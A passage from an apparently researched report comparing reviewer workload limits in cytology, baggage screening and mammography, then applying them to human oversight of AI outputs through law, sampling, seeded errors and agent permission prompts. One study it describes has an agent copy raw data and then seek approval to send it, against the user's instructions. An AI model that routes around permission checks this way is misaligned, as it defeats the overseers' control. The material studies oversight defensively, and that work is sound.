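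New York has a stricter limit. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) currently allows a screener to examine up to 80 cervical slides a day, and a laboratory director may raise this to 96 for someone with a good record. In August 2026 the department proposed raising the limit to 100. The proposal includes no detection data for either number.

Limits vary even more between countries. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists 25 to 50 slides a day in Italy, 32 in the United Kingdom, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. Countries may count slides and hours differently, but a range this wide suggests that there isn't enough evidence to establish the right limit.

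### When a machine chooses what to inspect

The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, or fields of view, that may contain abnormal cells. The FocalPoint system, approved in 2008, picks out ten. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in those fields, they can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest; otherwise, they must examine the whole slide.

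The FDA first allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint, using data from the manufacturers' trials. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, points out that no screener in those trials kept up the highest rates for eight hours. The ThinPrep screener with the highest average, 230 slides a day, worked only 4.2 hours a day and would have examined about 120 slides, which the trial scaled up to a full day. In the FocalPoint trial, no screener averaged more than five hours. This scaling assumes that people can work at the same pace all day without tiring or taking a break.

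Laboratories also disagreed about how to count a slide when the screener had looked at only part of it. In 2010 the FDA told them to count the selected fields as half a slide, a full manual review as one, and both together as one and a half. The total must not exceed 100. In one of the FDA's examples, a screener examines 115 slides and uses up 95 of the day's allowance:

| Type of review | Slides examined | Weight | Counts as |
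|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Selected fields only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Total | 115 | | 95 |

The weights allow for item size, which a plain count ignores. If a share *f* of machine-scanned slides needs a full review after the selected fields, the average slide counts as 0.5 + *f*. The most a screener can examine in eight hours is then:

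maximum slides = 100 ÷ (0.5 + *f*)

With no full reviews, the maximum is still 200. It drops to 142 if a fifth of the slides need one and to 100 if half do. The higher weight protects the screener's time by allowing 7.2 minutes for a slide that needs both kinds of review, but it also lets a laboratory get through more slides if its screeners do fewer full reviews.

A screener gets 2.4 minutes for a slide when checking only the selected fields. Elsheikh estimates that handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds and the computer work another 43. That leaves 53 seconds for the 22 ThinPrep fields, or 2.4 seconds each.

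The weights were later reviewed. Gutierrez describes a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study that timed 102 screeners. The median time for a full manual review roughly matched the limit of 100 slides a day, but slower screeners' times supported a lower limit. He proposed giving each screener personal weights, which the imaging system would update from their recent work. However, the study did not measure how long screeners need to find abnormal cells. If the weights depended only on speed, a screener who rushed would get a higher limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a set range, which would reduce this problem.

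Hologic, which makes ThinPrep, also sells a system that uses a neural network to select the cells a screener reviews. A slide can contain 5,000 to 100,000 cells. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the screener sees a gallery of 30 images, can open 30 more, and must view the whole gallery before giving a verdict. The screener can also explore the full slide image, but someone who relies on the gallery will miss any abnormal cell that the software leaves out, however slowly they work. Hologic (2024) advises laboratories to set a workload limit for each user of the system.

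### What happened when screeners sped up

The most detailed evidence on workload comes from a laboratory in Indianapolis. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) reports on three screeners who examined 9,667 slides in eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks and as fast as they felt was safe for the next three, then aimed for about 15% more in the last two. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

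| | Usual speed | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Hours of screening per day | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Daily count under the FDA's 2010 weights | 66 | 83 |

The last row shows the published averages with the FDA's weights applied. The legal maximum for 6.7 hours of screening is about 84, so the screeners worked almost exactly at the limit in the final phase, compared with about 72% of it at their usual speed.

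Pace is the more likely cause of the drop in abnormal findings, since screeners spent less time at the microscope each day in the final phase, which rules out longer hours. But all three screeners went through the phases in the same order, with no comparison group, so tiredness that built up over the eight weeks could have contributed.

The paper's figures for the final phase are inconsistent. The combined results list 300 abnormal slides among 3,107, which is 9.7%, not 8.3%. The counts for individual screeners add up to 267, or 8.6%. All three percentages are below the original 10.4%, but if 9.7% is right, chance could explain the decrease.

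Most of the drop was in slides with atypical cells of uncertain significance, the mildest abnormal category. Among these, the number that tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, rose from 89 to 102, roughly in line with the number of slides. The number without a positive test fell from 98 to 74. The slides that screeners stopped flagging therefore seem to have been mainly those less likely to matter. In interviews, screeners said they had raised their threshold for calling cells atypical and ignored subtle clues that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide. Mammogram readers similarly adopted a higher criterion later in a batch.

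The share of abnormal slides missed is a better measure of harm, and it nearly doubled. But there were only 11 misses at the usual speed and 21 in the final phase, so chance could explain that change too (p = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues note that the rescreeners probably overlooked many misses themselves, and report that the difference becomes significant if both counts are tripled to allow for this. Tripling the counts adds no evidence, however, because nobody observed the extra misses.

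The screeners' own sense of a safe speed may not have been reliable. When asked to go only as fast as felt safe, the fastest of the three went from 98 slides a day to 121 and reported a smaller share as abnormal (8.2%, down from 11.7%). Two of the three used a timer to keep up their pace. They sometimes couldn't tell whether yeast they had noticed was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier, which suggests that the pace also strained their memory.

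### Why professional bodies advised 70

A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, published advice on machine-assisted screening in September 2011, which three other professional societies endorsed. The task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day under the FDA's weights, which allows 100 slides if a fifth of them need a full review.

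The task force also relied on a FocalPoint study with the same design as the ThinPrep study. When its three screeners went from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day, the share they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Under the FDA's weights, their workload rose from about 67 to 79. The recommended 70 is slightly above the screeners' usual workload in both studies and below their faster one, which supports it as a cautious figure, but neither study compared 70 with, say, 75. The two studies included only six screeners, all chosen as good performers. Most screeners might do worse at the same speed, though some might learn to work faster safely with more time to adapt.

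Elsheikh also cites a 2010 review by Renshaw, which found that the ThinPrep system improved the detection of serious abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day but not above that. A laboratory that uses the time saved to screen more slides can therefore lose the improvement in detection. The comparison with manual screening also depends on how much time the manual screeners have. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* brought together three large trials and found that machine-assisted screening was less sensitive than manual screening for atypical squamous cells when the manual screeners worked less than six hours a day, examined no more than 50 slides and spent at least six minutes on each.

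The task force also said that a screener should spend no more than seven hours a day on Pap tests, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Data entry and other laboratory work don't count as breaks. Elsheikh cites evidence that most screeners become less accurate after four hours, so seven hours looks more like a workable maximum than the point where accuracy starts to fall.

It also set a minimum for full reviews, at 15% of slides or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal cells, whichever is higher. This guards against screeners who speed up by looking only at the selected fields. An Irish laboratory had reported full reviews on 3% of slides. But a screener could meet the minimum by fully reviewing easy slides, so the full-review rate is more useful as a warning sign than as proof of careful work.

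### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

Airport security limits continuous viewing time rather than the number of items. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues write that baggage screeners are given a break after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous viewing in response to the vigilance decrement, citing a 2015 European Commission regulation for the practice.

The airport field trial mentioned earlier found no loss of detection in self-chosen sessions of up to an hour, and screeners who chose when to stop also reported feeling more engaged. But the trial involved only 22 screeners, so it could have missed a modest difference, and it didn't test what would happen if an employer required everyone to work the full hour.

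In the trial, detection fell with time on task when bags arrived at a high rate, but there was little sign of this at low and medium rates. A fixed 20-minute limit may therefore be unnecessary in quiet periods, while a break after 20 minutes might help at busy times. The result is also relevant to reviewers who choose when to stop but can't control how quickly items reach them.

### Thirty to forty minutes of mammograms

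The 2006 European guidelines on breast screening said that readers' performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes. Backmann and colleagues convert this to a maximum of 120 cases, assuming each takes 20 to 30 seconds. They note that such recommendations rest mainly on expert opinion.

The figure of 120 cases comes from combining the longest session, 40 minutes, with the fastest reading, 20 seconds per case. Thirty minutes at 30 seconds per case gives 60 cases, and 40 minutes at the English median of 36 seconds gives about 67. A limit on cases therefore means different amounts of work for different readers, and a slow, careful reader may need much longer than 40 minutes to reach 120.

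Detection did not drop suddenly at any of these numbers in either the Norwegian or the English screening records, though the readers chose their own breaks.

Breast screening also has minimum workloads, because readers need practice. The English programme requires each reader to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and a European Commission initiative suggests between 3,500 and 11,000. A programme that cuts workloads to prevent fatigue could leave its readers with too little practice.

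### When a limit could do harm

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that organisations should test limits based on laboratory vigilance research in real work before adopting them. Mammogram readers in England flagged more healthy women after a break but didn't find more cancers, so requiring more frequent breaks could send more women for needless tests.

If the recall rate fell in a straight line between the published points, a reader who worked through 200 cases in a row would recall about 37 women per 1,000. If a rule split those cases into five batches of 40, with a break of at least 20 minutes before each, the reader would recall about 43. This rough estimate covers one reader's decisions and assumes that a compulsory break has the same effect as a voluntary one.

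Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast-screening experts read several sessions of up to 200 cases in a row if they wish, but say their results may not apply to other tasks. This objection to limits is strongest where people control their own pace, the material stays visible and a false alarm has serious consequences. It is weaker for airport screeners, who can't control how fast bags arrive. It doesn't count against the daily slide limit in cytology, which mainly restricts pace and doesn't tell screeners when to take a break.

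A maximum can also do harm if managers treat it as a quota. When the first imaging system came into use, Moriarty heard rumours of laboratories that told screeners to finish 200 slides before they could go home, but she didn't know of anyone who worked that way. A maximum is also hard to enforce, because an inspector has to compare the number of slides each person screened with the hours they spent on them. Bredt had never seen a laboratory discover for itself that a screener had exceeded the limit.

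### Which limits rest on data

| Work | Limit | Who set it | Basis | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual cytology, US | 100 slides in at least 8 hours | Federal government | Expert consensus | Times of 102 screeners, without a measure of detection |
| Machine-assisted cytology, original US limits | 200 or 170 slides a day | FDA | Manufacturers' trials, scaled up from part-day work | Two studies of three screeners each found fewer abnormal slides at 114 to 119 a day |
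| Machine-assisted cytology, US since 2010 | 100 a day, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | FDA | The manual limit, adjusted for the type of review | In one of those studies, the drop occurred almost exactly at this limit |
| Machine-assisted cytology, professional advice | Average of 70 a day with the same weights, and at most 7 hours | American Society of Cytopathology | Earlier research and the two small studies | No direct test of 70 |
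| Airport X-ray screening, Europe | 20 to 30 minutes before a break | European Commission | Concern about the vigilance decrement | One trial of 22 screeners found no loss with self-chosen sessions of up to 60 minutes |
| Mammography, Europe | 30 to 40 minutes, or at most about 120 cases | European guidelines, converted to cases by researchers | Mainly expert opinion | No sudden drop in Norwegian or English records |

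Only the recommendation of 70 slides is based on measurements of how the same people performed at different workloads, but that evidence comes from six screeners, and it supports a range better than an exact number. The original limits of 200 and 170 were also based on data, but the data described a working day that nobody had completed. The data behind the Cisco advice on lines of code didn't include a count of missed defects.

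The evidence is stronger for limiting pace than for limiting minutes. Screeners in both cytology studies reported fewer abnormal slides when they spent less time on each slide, and airport screeners' detection declined only when bags came quickly. The field studies of airport screeners and mammogram readers give little support for a compulsory break after 20 or 40 minutes when people can choose their own breaks.

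## Limits and working methods proposed for review of AI outputs

The main European laws on human oversight of AI require capable people with the power to step in, but let each organisation decide how much one person reviews. They contain no limit like cytology's 100 slides a day. Researchers and one AI company have proposed more specific rules, mostly without testing them.

### What the law requires

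Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording as of 27 July 2026). The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article sets no maximum number of items to review and no minimum time for each, and it doesn't mention workload or breaks.

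The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time to review, but the article doesn't define the word. The fuller text in activeMind.legal's *Article 26* leaves these organisations free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. They must also follow the provider's instructions, so a provider could perhaps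 set a batch limit in those instructions.

Data-protection law asks whether a person was really involved in a decision. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated. If it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must provide extra safeguards. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data-protection regulator, expects the reviewer to:

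- assess the decision at a point where the review can change the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the authority to alter the decision
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data into account.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) does not specify a number of items or minutes. It was still out for consultation, so the details may change. EU guidelines adopted in 2018 take a similar position, warning that an organisation can't avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement", as quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* from the AEPD, Spain's data-protection authority.

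A large batch can change the legal status of a decision even though no rule mentions batch size. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reads the job applications that software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. Employers may still work this way, but they must provide the safeguards required for solely automated decisions.

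The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, comes closest to recommending a workload limit. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for "appropriate and sufficient time for review" and duties that don't overload the reviewer. One of its examples is a Polish system that sorted job seekers into categories. Advisers could override the categories but couldn't do so effectively, partly because their workloads were excessive.

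The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a "maximum workload quota for each shift" but gives no figure. It also lists cool-down periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions, rotation between tasks, and freedom from other duties during oversight work. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves, but it isn't a test of legal compliance.

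### Three proposals

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the skills and attention that supervision needs. It proposes enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes supervision among several people. It also proposes that employers drop output targets that discourage careful checking. The position paper doesn't test these measures or specify how long a shift or break should be.

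Mitchell and colleagues would also monitor reviewers for signs of declining attention, such as shorter review times with an unchanged approval rate. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Reviewers who know about the measure could also leave items open for longer without reading them.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting the work that reaches reviewers at institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Software would score each submission from things it can count, without judging the content. It would divide each count by the usual figure for that field, raise any result below one to one, and multiply the results together. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims, three times the usual length and half the usual number of references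 would score 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

Submissions above a threshold would have to wait. In the version the paper analyses, a verified person must spend their own time waiting for each one. At a threshold of 3, the application above would face twice the basic wait but keep its legal filing date. The institution would also cap total review time, for instance at 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished work over.

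The paper would set the cap below the workload at which error rates start to rise, with a safety margin. The Norwegian mammogram estimates show no such point, because the hit rate declined steadily from early in the batch. The cap protects reviewers but does not clear the queue. If submissions keep growing by a fixed percentage each year and capacity doesn't, the institution must admit a smaller share each year or let the backlog grow. With the load growing at 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would delay the overload by only 2.6 years.

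*Flow-by-Flow* has not been tested in use, and nobody has checked its score against real review times. In its simulation, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers and tools alone, but the input ranges were assumptions. Some evidence supports parts of the idea. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer of them. The paper also cites research finding that patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. A company that reviews its own agents' code has the simpler option of telling the agents to produce less.

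The most specific numbers come from Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic says the tool returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, which is how it defines an agent that can't make progress. Anthropic tested the classifier but reports no test of either number.

These thresholds determine when a person takes over, not how much that person can review. Random false alarms would rarely trigger them. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic reported earlier for ordinary actions, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. A session that reaches a threshold more likely has a persistent problem, such as an agent that keeps trying a forbidden action. The developer then has to judge prompts in an unusually difficult session, perhaps without having followed the earlier steps. Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands even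 early in a session, so returning to manual approval is not necessarily safer.

### Deriving a batch limit from data

The Norwegian estimates can be used to calculate a batch limit, but the answer depends heavily on the goal.

If a screening programme wants a hit rate of at least 87% on every case, the limit would be about 95 cases per batch, or 90 with a small margin. The estimated hit rate falls from 87.7% at the 60th case to 85.9% at the 150th, or 0.02 percentage points per case, so it reaches 87% about 35 cases after the 60th. If the programme wanted only the average over the batch to stay above 87%, the limit would be about 190 cases.

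Now suppose the programme wants to find as many cancers as possible per hour of staff time, counting a 15-minute break after each batch. The quantity to maximise is:

cancers found per hour = p × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) ÷ (N × t + B)

Here p is the share of women with cancer, h₁ to h_N are the hit rates at each position, N is the batch size, t is the time per case and B is the length of the break, both in hours. A longer batch spreads the break time over more cases but adds cases with lower hit rates. The reader should continue until the next case would yield fewer cancers per hour than the average for the whole cycle, including the break.

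The table assumes 27 seconds per case and five cancers per 1,000 women. The last row extends the Norwegian trend beyond the 300th case, so it is the least certain.

| Batch size | Hit rate on the last case | Average hit rate | Cases per hour, with breaks | Cancers found per 100 hours | Cancers missed per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87.1% | 88.0% | 97 | 42.8 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 86.9% | 114 | 49.7 | 7.5 |
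| 300 | 82.4% | 85.8% | 120 | 51.5 | 8.5 |
| 450 | 78.3% | 84.0% | 124 | 52.1 | 9.9 |

The number found per hour peaks at a batch size of about 450, five times the limit for the 87% floor. The peak is very flat, so a batch of 300 yields nearly as many per hour. With a five-minute break, the best batch size would be about 290.

Maximising cancers found per hour makes sense if there are more women than the readers can get to. If the programme will read every woman's mammograms anyway, it is more useful to weigh the benefits of shorter batches against their drawbacks. For 10,000 women, a reader working in batches of 90 would find about two more cancers than one working in batches of 450, but would need about 22 more hours and raise about 120 more false alarms. Whether shorter batches are worthwhile depends on how the programme values a missed cancer, a needless recall and an hour of a reader's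 time.

All of these figures assume that a break restores detection to its level at the start of a batch, which the English records don't support. A short break only partly reversed the fall in recalls, and readers didn't find more cancers after one. If breaks restored nothing, readers would find the most cancers per hour by taking no breaks. The calculation also uses a constant reading time, although the Norwegian radiologists sped up. Their hit rates omit cancers that both readers missed, so true sensitivity may have been below 87% from the first case.

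A team reviewing AI outputs could do the same calculation with its own hit rates, but measuring them takes many seeded errors. The team would need about 80 at each of two positions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in hit rate from 80% to 60%, and about 6,600 at each to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 88.6% to 87%. Most teams could therefore detect a large decline but not set a precise limit.

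### Reviewing the riskiest items

An organisation can send reviewers only the items most likely to be faulty, instead of limiting the batch. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and software selects 200 outputs that include 12 of the faulty ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty outputs they see would catch 9.6 of the 12 on average and miss 2.4. The other eight would never be reviewed, so the process would catch 48% of all faulty outputs.

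The share of faulty items in the selected batch would be 6% instead of 2%, and the search experiments suggest that people miss fewer faults when faults are more common. In Yan's experiment, the one direct comparison on AI agents, an AI model removed eight of 18 permission prompts, but this did not reduce the share of overreach that people approved in the remaining ten.

Using software to select which outputs people review saves a lot of reviewer time, but it relies on the software to detect risk. If the software has the same blind spots as the system that produced the outputs, reviewers will never see some of the worst faults. Selection also creates a legal problem where the outputs are significant decisions about people, because the ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every case, not only those the software ranks highly.

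### Random sampling

A random sample can reveal faults that a risk score overlooks. It also gives an estimate of how common faults are in everything the organisation releases. If a careful check of n randomly chosen items finds no faults, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below p when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small error rates, n is roughly 3 divided by p. The last column shows how the requirement grows if the checker catches only 70% of faults.

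| Error rate to rule out | Items needed, perfect checker | Items needed, 70% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 2% | 149 | 213 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

These numbers apply only if the checker finds no faults. If they find one, even a perfect checker would need about 473 items instead of 299 to rule out an error rate of 1%.

The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. An organisation learns more from the same percentage when it has more decisions to sample. Ten per cent of 500 decisions is 50, and if all 50 are free of errors, the organisation can rule out only an error rate above about 6%. Ten per cent of 50,000 is 5,000, and if all of those are free of errors, it can rule out a rate above 0.06%.

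Rechecking a sample of approved items can also give a rough estimate of the hit rate, the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags. Suppose a reviewer flags 14 faulty items and approves 980 others, and a perfect second check of 300 of the approved items finds 2 faults. That suggests the reviewer missed about 6.5 faults in all, for a hit rate of 68%. But with so few faults in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 88%.

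Sampling is a weak safeguard because a 10% sample can stop at most about 10% of faults before they take effect. The ICO also says that ad hoc spot-checks aren't sufficient for meaningful human involvement, since decisions about some people would go unchecked. Sampling therefore works better for measuring another form of review than for replacing it.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors measure the hit rate directly and may also improve it. Scattered known targets improved the hit rate in Becker and colleagues' search task, although the participants were not reviewing AI outputs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a seeded error should take a break, change tasks or get more training.

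One missed seeded error is too little evidence to justify interrupting a reviewer. A reviewer with an 80% hit rate will miss one in five, so a rule based on a single miss would regularly interrupt good reviewers. A rule based on three misses in a row would be less sensitive to chance, but it would take a long time to identify a weaker reviewer. Any given run of three seeded errors would trigger it 0.8% of the time for a reviewer with an 80% hit rate and 6.4% of the time for one with a 60% hit rate.

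Estimating a hit rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 seeded errors. At one seeded error for every 50 real items, the reviewer has to check 4,000 real items. The seeded errors would add only 2% to the number of items, but if one real item in 200 is faulty, they would raise the error rate from 0.5% to about 2.5%. This might make the reviewer more alert, so the measured hit rate could be higher than the hit rate without seeded errors.

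Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, reviewers will learn to spot them and may still miss the real ones. The organisation needs a dependable way to remove planted errors too, since an uncaught one in a clinical note or a program could do harm. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only where they won't affect individuals or impair the reviewer's performance.

### A second independent reviewer

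If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and their misses are independent, together they will catch 91%, because both miss only 30% × 30% = 9%. But if either reviewer can block an item, two reviewers who each wrongly flag 5% of sound items would together block about 10% of them.

In practice, two reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose neither reviewer can recognise the same fifth of the faults, and each independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each catches 70% of all faults, but together they catch only 79%.

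The second review also takes as much time as the first, and that time might be better spent letting one person read for longer. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who catches 70% of faults in 24 minutes would catch 91% in 48 minutes, the same as two independent reviewers working 24 minutes each. A second reviewer is more valuable if they have different expertise, and less so if they must first spend ten minutes understanding the item.

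Breast-screening programmes in Norway and England use two readers, but the batch-size studies compared positions and reading orders and did not compare one reader with two. The EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for high-stakes decisions, but neither it nor Article 14 gives a measured benefit. A second reviewer of AI outputs is therefore easiest to justify where a missed fault would be serious enough to warrant doubling the cost of review.

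### Prompts that show consequences

A better prompt can help a reviewer who lacks the information to judge an item. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the agent copied the raw data in an earlier step.

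In one experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers were split into four groups of 20, each shown a different kind of prompt. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The conventional prompt briefly described the action. The second kind added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the consequence prompt, contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice data.

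| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last two columns, calculated from the pooled approval rates, suggest that people with more information were better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones and more inclined to refuse.

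Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of connecting those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people shown the consequence statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions than people shown the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

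The consequence prompt took twice as long to review as the conventional one. At 100 prompts a day, review time would rise from about 27 minutes to 55. A reviewer who had only 27 minutes and used the consequence prompt to check a random half of the actions would stop about 37% of unsafe actions, compared with 45% if they checked every action with the conventional prompt. Using the consequence prompt therefore requires either more review time or a good way to choose which actions people review.

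In practice, software would also have to work out the consequences correctly. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a statement that left out the fact that mattered. Half of the actions were unsafe and each person made only 12 decisions, so it also doesn't show whether people would still read the statements carefully at the 100th prompt if nearly all the earlier actions had been safe.
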